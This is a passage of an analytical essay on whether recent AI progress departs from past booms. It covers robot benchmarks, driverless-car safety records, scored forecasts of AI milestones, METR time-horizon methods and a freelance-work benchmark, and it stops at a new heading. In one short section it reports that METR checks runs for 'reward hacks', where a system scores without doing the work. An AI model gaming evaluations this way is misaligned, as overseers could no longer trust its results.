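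Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many benchmarks and finds the same trend. On five benchmarks tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent in a year, then to 43 per cent in the next three months. Language models now rank first and second, ahead of every system built specifically for robots. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it gains from interest in the subject, but it also reports that robots are still slow and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

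These rankings are some of the strongest evidence for the break view in this field, because the leading models were not designed mainly for robots. As they improved at coding and spatial reasoning, they also got better at controlling robots. Earlier models that Anthropic tested mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but did much better when supervising a pre-trained controller. Speed is still a problem, since a language model takes time to think between commands. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay hosted by MIT, also warns that such control may be less reliable than established robotic systems.

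### What 96 per cent means over twenty steps

A success rate that sounds high for one action can be poor for a whole job. If a job has twenty steps, each succeeds 96 per cent of the time, and the failures are independent, the chance of completing it without a mistake is

0.96^20 = 0.44

or 44 per cent. If Apollo's rate applies to each bracket, it would fill fewer than half of its twenty-bracket containers correctly. To get 96 per cent of them right, it would need to succeed with 99.8 per cent of brackets.

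The calculation assumes that one failure ruins the job, which often isn't so. If the robot notices every failure and can try once more with the same chance of success, each step fails only 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16 per cent of the time, and the chance of completing all twenty steps rises to 97 per cent. Noticing mistakes can therefore improve reliability as much as avoiding them, but only when the mistake can be undone. A robot can pick up a dropped bracket, but it can't retry with a broken wine glass.

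| Success per step (%) | Twenty steps, no second try (%) | Twenty steps, one second try each (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 12 | 82 |
| 96 | 44 | 97 |
| 99 | 82 | 99.8 |

### The argument about touch

Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, thinks today's humanoid robots are learning from the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he objects to plans by Tesla and the start-up Figure to train robots mainly on video of people using their hands.

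His argument starts from the successes of deep learning. Speech recognisers do not usually learn from the raw signal of a microphone. Engineers first split it into short frames and frequency bands, using methods that telephone companies developed to send speech down a wire. Image recognition and language models also rely on long experience of capturing and storing pictures and text. Nobody has comparable technology for recording touch and playing it back, so there is no established way to collect touch data.

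Brooks then argues that dexterity needs touch. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In a film from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long, though she can see her hand and feel the rest of it. Brooks also doubts that robots should learn a policy, which goes straight from the present sensation to the next action. People seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He expects the first profitable humanoid robot with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

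The most damaging reply to Brooks comes from Benjie Holson, a colleague at Robust.AI whom Brooks had cited. Holson had proposed fifteen everyday tasks as a test for humanoids, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. He later visited the company Physical Intelligence, whose robots inserted a key and spread peanut butter using cameras alone, though he had thought both tasks required a sense of force. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he said that he had "wildly underestimated" what vision and simple grippers could do, and that more demonstrations had apparently been enough.

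Readers of Brooks's essay raised other objections. One pointed out that sceptics had said the same about language, which people learn by connecting words to things, yet language models became fluent without any contact with those things. Another mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that she cannot do everything other people can do with their hands, such as picking the right object out of a bag without looking, whereas the companies promise a robot that can replace any manual worker.

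Brooks has a financial interest, since his company sells wheeled robots and competes with makers of humanoids for investors. Even so, Holson's change of mind is strong evidence against the broad claim that cameras are not enough for dexterity. The claim still stands for work that the robot can't see, which includes much of what nurses and mechanics do.

Brooks's warning about falls is separate and harder to answer. Most humanoids keep their balance by driving powerful motors hard whenever they start to tip. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times the mass, and its flailing leg has roughly eight times the energy. The safety of standing beside a small humanoid is therefore little evidence that a full-sized one is safe. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized robot while it walks, which would rule out most work in a home.

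### Driverless cars

DARPA gave up on its driverless vehicle in 1987 and returned to the idea in 2004 with a desert race. The best entrant covered about 7 of the 142 miles. A year later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Google started its own driverless car project in 2009, and companies made a series of promises over the next decade.

| Year | Who | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
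| 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people would have access to driverless cars within five years | Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020 |
| 2015 | Elon Musk, Tesla | Complete autonomy in about two years | Tesla began a small robotaxi service in 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat |
| 2016 | Ford | Large numbers of cars without steering wheels in 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
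| 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Most Lyft rides in driverless cars within five years | Lyft sold its driverless-car division in 2021 |

The demonstrations behind these promises were real, but they gave little evidence about rare events. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. A car that made a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles would seem perfect on a test drive but be far worse than an average driver.

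Two accidents did the most to slow the driverless car industry. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Investigators found that the car's software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and did not account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. The safety driver had been watching a video. In October 2023 a car with a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the next year.

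Waymo kept going, and by November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

This is Waymo's own analysis, and the human crash rate is the less reliable of its two figures. American companies have to report driverless crashes to the federal regulator, so outsiders can check Waymo's count. The human rate depends on which drivers and roads count as comparable, and on how many crashes are assumed to go unreported. Still, errors in that rate would have to be very large to cancel a difference of 82 per cent. There is too little data to settle whether the cars prevent deaths. The United States has a little over one road death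 per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to cause only about three over the distance in Waymo's analysis.

Injury statistics also leave out some kinds of failure. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, November 2026).

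The promise of driverless cars has also shrunk. Brooks notes that in 2018 a self-driving car meant one that would go wherever its owner told it, without further help. It now means a car with nobody in the driver's seat, while people at a remote centre watch and occasionally send instructions.

### Whether a service area makes driving a specified task

Waymo's cars drive only inside service areas that the company has mapped in detail, and the company decides which roads they use and in what weather. People who hold the narrow-task view can argue that these limits turn driving into a specified task.

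Driving is only partly suited to AI. The outputs have always been simple, since a car can only steer, speed up, slow down and signal. Most of the goals are clear too: arrive, hit nobody and obey the law. But these goals conflict when a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the only way round it crosses a solid line. Waymo can replay recorded drives in a simulator and change the details, although the simulated pedestrians will only do things that somebody recorded or thought of. Keeping cars within a service area does the most to limit the inputs, because it fixes the streets, signs and speed limits they encounter. It can't limit what other people do on those streets, such as when a row of patrol cars drives slowly to hold back traffic.

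City driving is a much more clearly specified task than running a household, but much less clearly specified than Go. The success of driverless cars at half a million rides a week counts against the claim that AI has solved only specified tasks, though less strongly because people still help the cars remotely.

Waymo's expansion gives mixed evidence on whether driving skill carries over from one setting to another. The company took almost four years to get from its public opening near Phoenix to serving everybody in San Francisco, in June 2024. It then opened in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta within about a year. This suggests that skill gained in earlier cities helped in later ones, though permits and money also affected the pace. Skill seems to have carried over less well to freeways. They have no pedestrians or traffic lights and are in most respects simpler than city streets, yet Waymo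 began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025 and has had to suspend them twice since.

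## Whether progress beat the forecasts

Part of the case for calling the present AI boom a break from earlier ones is that AI's gains since 2012 came sooner than informed people expected, though driverless cars arrived years later than companies had promised. People who know an outcome find it hard to recall how unlikely it once seemed, so forecasts written down beforehand, with a date and a scoring rule, are a better test of that claim than memory.

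### AlphaGo

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Google DeepMind calls the win "a decade ahead of its time". The ten-year figure comes from remarks by specialists such as Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, one of the strongest earlier Go programs.

But Brundage wrote in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), published the day before the match began, that he knew of no rigorous survey of what experts expected. Some forecasts had also been much closer. Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved one form of poker, said in 2015 that a superhuman Go program was at most five years away. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in the strength of Go programs and predicted that they would overtake people in four years, which was off by one year.

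AlphaGo was also a far bigger effort than the programs in that trend. Its largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 GPUs, and Brundage found no other Go program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors. On 48 processors and one GPU, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone. Much of the surprise therefore came from how much a company was willing to spend on Go, which Go specialists had no particular reason to foresee.

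### The 2021 contest

In August 2021, the group led by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt offered prizes for predicting the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. The first results came in 2022.

| Benchmark | Forecast (%) | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (difficult mathematics problems) | 12.7 | 50.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1 | 67.5 |
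| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0 | 75.3 |
| CIFAR-10 with adversarial changes (naming objects in altered pictures) | 70.4 | 66.6 |

Only one of the four benchmarks measured robustness. It tested classifiers against adversarial changes, which are small alterations calculated to fool them. It was also the only benchmark on which progress fell short of the forecast.

The forecasters also gave a range for each result that they thought was 90 per cent likely to contain it. The scores on MATH and MMLU fell outside their ranges. The best score on MATH was 6.9 per cent when the contest opened, and the forecasters did not expect it to pass 50 per cent until 2025.

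The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the prizes came to about $20 per person for each question. The contest's website also limited how wide a range they could enter. But Steinhardt separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, which used software without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50.3 per cent in 2026, and a model reached that score in 2022. That result came out on the day the forecasts fell due, so a delay of one day would have made the forecasters look much better.

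In the contest's second year, machine-learning researchers gave probabilities that better matched the results. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, still expected too little progress, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in various subjects between June and October 2022, mostly after the surprise on MATH. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities they had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. One question concerned QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension. Another concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, at which AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

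| Outcome | Experts (%) | Superforecasters (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4 | 9.3 | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 25.0 | 7.2 | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5 | 20.1 | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6 | 2.3 | 3.7 |

One way to compare the two groups is to multiply each group's probabilities together:

experts: 0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086 = 0.0020, or 1 in 500

superforecasters: 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 = 0.000031, or 1 in 32,000

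The experts' figure is about 65 times the superforecasters', but that ratio overstates the evidence that the experts understood AI better. Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the four questions are independent, and they are not, because a better language model improves the scores on all of them. At the other extreme, if one underlying fact, such as how fast language models improve, decided all four, the chance of all four outcomes happening would be the chance of the least likely one, which is 8.6 per cent for the experts and 2.3 per cent for the superforecasters. The ratio would then be 3.7. The true ratio is somewhere between 3.7 and 65, and probably nearer 3.7.

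The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. General pessimism about technology therefore doesn't explain their low expectations of AI.

Over all 38 questions that had come due by mid-2025, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individually, neither group did better than two very simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Both methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that move slowly. Only a few questions were about AI benchmarks, where predicting no change would have been badly wrong.

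There is some reason to expect past trends to predict progress in AI too. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, points out that progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been remarkably regular over long periods, even though nobody can predict individual breakthroughs. But in 2021 the MATH benchmark was new and few models had been tested on it, so there was hardly any trend to extend.

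### Forecasts that came close

By the end of 2024, forecasters had a longer record of AI progress to draw on. The website AI Digest asked readers to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
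| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

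These forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks and too optimistic on one. It helped them that OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 per cent. They were also unusual in that half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Progress in 2025 was therefore about as fast as these enthusiasts had expected, and much faster than most people expected.

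Even these enthusiasts predicted only about half the true revenue. Part of the error came from the survey, whose starting figure was out of date. The three companies' combined revenue rate was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple, when it grew nearly fivefold, so even the correct starting figure would have led them to predict at most $19.2 billion.

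By contrast, forecasters in an earlier tournament on the site Metaculus showed no overall tendency to overestimate or underestimate. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had been settled by June 2023. The forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the share prices of technology companies, though this could be chance.

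This could mean that AI improves quickly on tests while its wider effects lag behind, but Prieto doubts that some of the questions measured AI at all. One set was about a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. Another counted new papers over about six months, a number that depends heavily on when conference deadlines fall. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT was released or soon afterwards, so they cover little of the period when AI products became widespread.

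### Results in 2026

In mid-January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who had come third in the AI Digest survey, published ten predictions for the year. She gave five of them an 80 per cent chance each and five harder ones a 20 per cent chance each, so she expected five of the ten to come true. She checked them in August in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

An AI model had finished a Pokémon game, and several systems had achieved perfect scores at the 2026 mathematical olympiad, a year after every model had failed the hardest problem at the 2025 one. Models could probably also produce a simple story game that people would buy. Cotra counts a fourth prediction as beaten "in spirit", because AI agents had proved new results good enough for a leading mathematics journal, though other people doubted that the agents could write the papers unaided. Nobody had reported an AI organising a child's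 birthday party from start to finish, and AI was still far from being able to organise a wedding.

That makes three or four successes by mid-August. If successes arrived evenly through the year, she should have expected about three. She estimates that milestones came 30 to 50 per cent faster than she predicted. She also notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI.

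Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has asked a larger group the same kinds of question through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the panel's forecasts predicted much slower progress than the heads of AI companies did. In August and September 2025 the panel estimated when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. The median expert gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

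About a year later, in September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with its model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on it the next day and confirmed that it was valid. As recently as 12 August, *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* (Howlett) had correctly reported that Claude could not prove the hypothesis.

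The panel's doubters noted that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, and some thought that current AI could not produce the new concepts required. Others relied on the prize rules, under which the institute must wait at least two years after publication before paying. The institute will not award the prize for the Riemann hypothesis until mathematicians understand the proof, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026). Those who relied on the rules may therefore have been right about the payment, but the panel's question was about solving the problem.

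Optimists on the panel had cited the head of DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians could solve one of the problems within a year or a year and a half. A competitor solved what was apparently the same problem about 20 months later.

The panel also underestimated progress in programming. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of a coding benchmark to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The model solved five of only 15 problems, so the score is weak evidence that the forecast was off by five years. A reader pointed out that earlier models had solved three different problems between them, though no single model had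 solved more than one.

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with 50 per cent success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The evaluation group METR also measures a stricter version that requires 80 per cent success. In a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP's experts expected the stricter figure to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours on that measure.

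Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated that progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months typically took six to 18 months. Todd, who had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, says his own forecasts were also too slow.

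### Radiologists and other missed dates

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped start the present boom, made its best-known failed prediction. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. A trainee doctor wrote in The New Republic that a few acquaintances had chosen other careers because of such predictions.

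Ten years later the United States has about 10 per cent more radiologists, but too few to meet demand. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that radiologists' average salary was $571,000 in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, and about a fifth had been open for more than 60 days. The government expects employment in radiology to grow by 5 per cent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 per cent for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

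Hinton combined a prediction that AI would take over the diagnostic task with advice to stop training radiologists. Gans separates the two in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*. The advice was plainly wrong. Reading scans is only one of a radiologist's tasks, and doctors who save time on it spend more time consulting colleagues and treating patients. Cheaper and faster imaging, partly due to AI, has also increased the number of scans. The American public health insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor gives the final reading.

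The prediction about the task is harder to judge, because Hinton did not say what test would show that a machine reads scans better. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, he has since conceded that he focused too narrowly on image analysis and expected change too soon, but maintains that he was right about the direction. Companies that sold diagnosis programs in the 1980s made a similar mistake.

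*我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, gives a much longer list of missed dates. The media outlet 动察Beating collected 239 public predictions and promises about AI that named a target year. The oldest is from 1958, when Herbert Simon and Allen Newell said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39 years.

| Outcome | Number |
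|---|---|
| Kept on time | 13 |
| Kept late | 5 |
| Partly kept | 17 |
| Not kept so far | 89 |

According to the article, about 10 per cent of the promises in this table (13 of 124) were kept on time. Those kept late took between 1.8 and 3.7 times as long as promised.

This list is a media compilation dominated by a few sources. Elon Musk made 78 of the 239 promises, and 95 of them concern driverless cars, which progressed most slowly of the fields with the most company promises. Many of the promises also came from people raising money, and the article notes that optimistic timetables attract investment before the technology is ready. The list is good evidence that investors should distrust companies' dates, but much weaker evidence of what independent forecasters expected or of progress in fields where nobody made a promise.

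### How the choice of questions decides the verdict

Suppose a forecaster answers 100 questions about AI and gives a range for each that is 90 per cent likely to contain the result. If the forecaster is perfectly calibrated and unbiased, about five results will still fall above the range and five below it. People will say that AI keeps beating expectations or that it is all hype, depending on whether they remember only the high results or only the low ones.

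Something like this happened with AlphaGo, where people repeated Coulom's forecast of a decade and forgot Yamashita's forecast of four years. Successes that arrive on schedule are also less newsworthy. The remedy is to choose the forecasting questions in advance and score the answers to all of them, as the contests and surveys did.

How accurate forecasters appear depends on which questions they are asked. The Metaculus forecasters looked unbiased overall because the tournament included questions about supercomputers and papers as well as benchmarks. With more benchmark questions they would have looked too cautious, and with fewer they would have looked too hopeful. Forecasting contests also need questions with clear answers, which favours specified tasks, where AI does best. For example, it is much easier to settle whether a program won a gold medal than whether it runs an office well. The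 record of forecasts therefore probably exaggerates how far AI in general has exceeded expectations.

### What a surprise is evidence of

A surprise can mean that progress was unusually fast or that the forecast was poor. One way to tell is to check whether a simple method using only what people knew at the time would have forecast better. It would have for Go, so that surprise is more a sign of poor forecasting by specialists than of unusually fast progress in AI. For MATH in 2022, even well-paid forecasters with a good record were far off, and there was little trend in earlier results to extend. That result is better evidence of a real jump, as are the solutions to Millennium Prize Problems within about a year of the panel's forecast.

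The errors have also changed direction. Simon and other founders of the field expected far too much progress, whereas most forecasters since 2021 have underestimated progress on benchmarks. This favours the break view, but part of the change comes from who is forecasting. Simon was predicting the success of his own field, while recent forecasting contests reward accuracy. People who build AI products still tend to predict dates that are too early.

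Surprise is also hard to reconcile with another premise of the break view, that performance rises predictably as developers add computing power and data. If progress is predictable, people who follow it closely should stop being surprised. Benchmark results in 2025 mostly did not surprise the AI Digest forecasters. Their success does not count against the break view, because a steady, rapid trend that people can forecast would be a greater departure from earlier booms than a series of shocks.

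Gains therefore came sooner than expected in mathematics, language and programming, and in AI companies' 2025 revenue, but not in driverless cars or in AI's effect on radiologists' jobs. The gains that beat expectations show that progress was fast, but they are only weak evidence that it differs in kind from earlier progress.

### The forecasts of June and November 2026

Forecasters now disagree by more than 20 years about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecasts from LEAP's members. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance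 that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' date is 2047.

In November the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published a very different view. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This means roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

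The main reason for the change was a METR study of Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the study and estimated that scores on an internal index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, or about 29 points a year instead of 15. The statistical range was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about test difficulty gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up, but called this very uncertain. The public version of the report leaves out the specific evidence that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. The study is a thin basis for moving a forecast by more than a year, though the forecasters openly say they depend on it.

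Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from different definitions. A system could replace AI researchers at one company long before it outperformed lawyers, accountants and managers everywhere at an affordable price. LEAP's members also answered before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's study. The remaining disagreement is about whether automating AI research would quickly lead to the automation of all other work, and no forecasting contest has yet produced a result on that question.

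Forecasters' track records don't show whom to believe. LEAP's experts have repeatedly underestimated progress, but in 2021 Eli Lifland, the lead author of the November forecast, also badly underestimated future progress on the MATH benchmark. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 forecast the next year about as well as people who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions likewise had almost no correlation with beliefs about the dangers of the coming century.

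## Whether AI can do work that nobody has specified in advance

Much of the disagreement over dates is about whether success at one kind of work carries over to others, and the break view and the narrow-task view disagree about this too. If AI can do only specified tasks, it should fail when nobody has fixed the inputs, outputs or measure of success in advance. By late 2026, paid work, AI research and mathematics had produced enough evidence to check whether it does.

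### Where one model has replaced many

Ten years ago, a company that wanted to translate letters, describe photographs and answer customers' questions needed a separate system for each task. One general-purpose model can now do all three and also write programs. General-purpose models have overtaken specialized systems in translation and on several robot benchmarks, but a classifier trained for ImageNet still labelled ImageNet photographs better than GPT-5.4.

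Protein structure prediction and weather forecasting are the clearest exceptions. AlphaFold and the learned weather models learn from archives of measurements, which are very different from the text that language models learn to predict. They also take little computing power to run, so there is little reason to replace them with far larger models. A general-purpose model can instead run the specialised program, as a scientist would.

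A general-purpose model accepts requests that its developers never specified, but it may not do the work well. Most attempts to assess its performance start from the length of the task.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group measures a time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. METR pays skilled people, who have about five years' relevant experience on average, to do the tasks and times them. Most tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The people generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI and try to work fast. METR averages the times of those who succeed and uses an expert's estimate for tasks without reliable times.

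The AI system then attempts each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for "reward hacks", in which the system gets the score without doing the work.

METR next fits a curve that gives the probability of success for a task of any length. It is a logistic curve in the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, which means it can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

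where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t / h is 1 and p is one half, whatever the value of b.

The same curve shows why a 50 per cent horizon is a poor guide to what people can safely delegate. Suppose h is 27 hours and b is 1.

| Success rate the user needs (%) | Longest task |
|---|---|
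| 50 | 27 hours |
| 80 | 6 hours 45 minutes |
| 90 | 3 hours |
| 99 | 16 minutes |

The last row is an extrapolation. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would distort the result.

GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who has learned which tasks it consistently completes can rely on it for those more than the average suggests.

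The horizon measures difficulty, not how long a system can run by itself. When AI systems succeed at a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

### The results of November 2026

Models improved so fast that METR's test became almost too easy to measure them. In January 2026, METR (2026) reported that few of its tasks were still too hard for the newest models, and by May it warned that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. It then added longer and more open-ended tasks.

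Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's new tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. The best time horizon in March 2025 was about an hour, and GPT-2's, in 2019, was two seconds, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. A doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by ten in a year, compared with less than four at the average pace since 2019, which METR calculated in January as a doubling every 196 days.

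METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more certain than its estimate of how long they are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as individual people's times differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. The newest horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The growth estimate could also be biased if METR assigned its best people to the hardest tasks, because those tasks would then look shorter than they should.

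Multiplying task length by the same factor probably does not add the same amount of difficulty each time, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but does not affect the growth since March 2025, all of which is above 30 minutes.

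A more serious limit is that a program can check most of the answers to METR's tasks. Where a computer can score every attempt, a model can practise by reinforcement learning as often as its developer can afford, so AI should improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to test. METR found in earlier work that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result. Code can pass every automatic test and still be too untidy to maintain.

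Results on METR's new open-ended tasks confirm the difference. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. The designs have also improved, though. METR rated the best recent ones "borderline above the bar", while the best from a year earlier were clearly below it. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

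Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that many people who share METR's chart imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of office workers. METR rejects this reading. Its tasks are self-contained so that a newcomer can do them, but most jobs depend on other people and on what an employee has learned over months.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary paid work. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 paid projects that freelancers had already completed, including architectural drawings, product animations, video games and data analysis. The average project had taken a person about 29 hours. Each AI system received the client's brief and files, and people judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work in place of the freelancer's.

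In the first results, from October 2025, the best system, Manus, scored 2.5 per cent, or six projects out of 240. Many submissions were incomplete, and some files would not open. This strongly supported the narrow-task view at the time, since the same generation of models did very well on exams, but it is weak evidence about December 2026. If time horizons have doubled every 3.6 months since then, they are now about 15 times as long. But many of the projects require a model to look carefully at a drawing or a film, so gains on METR's software tasks may not fully carry over.

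### Research inside AI companies

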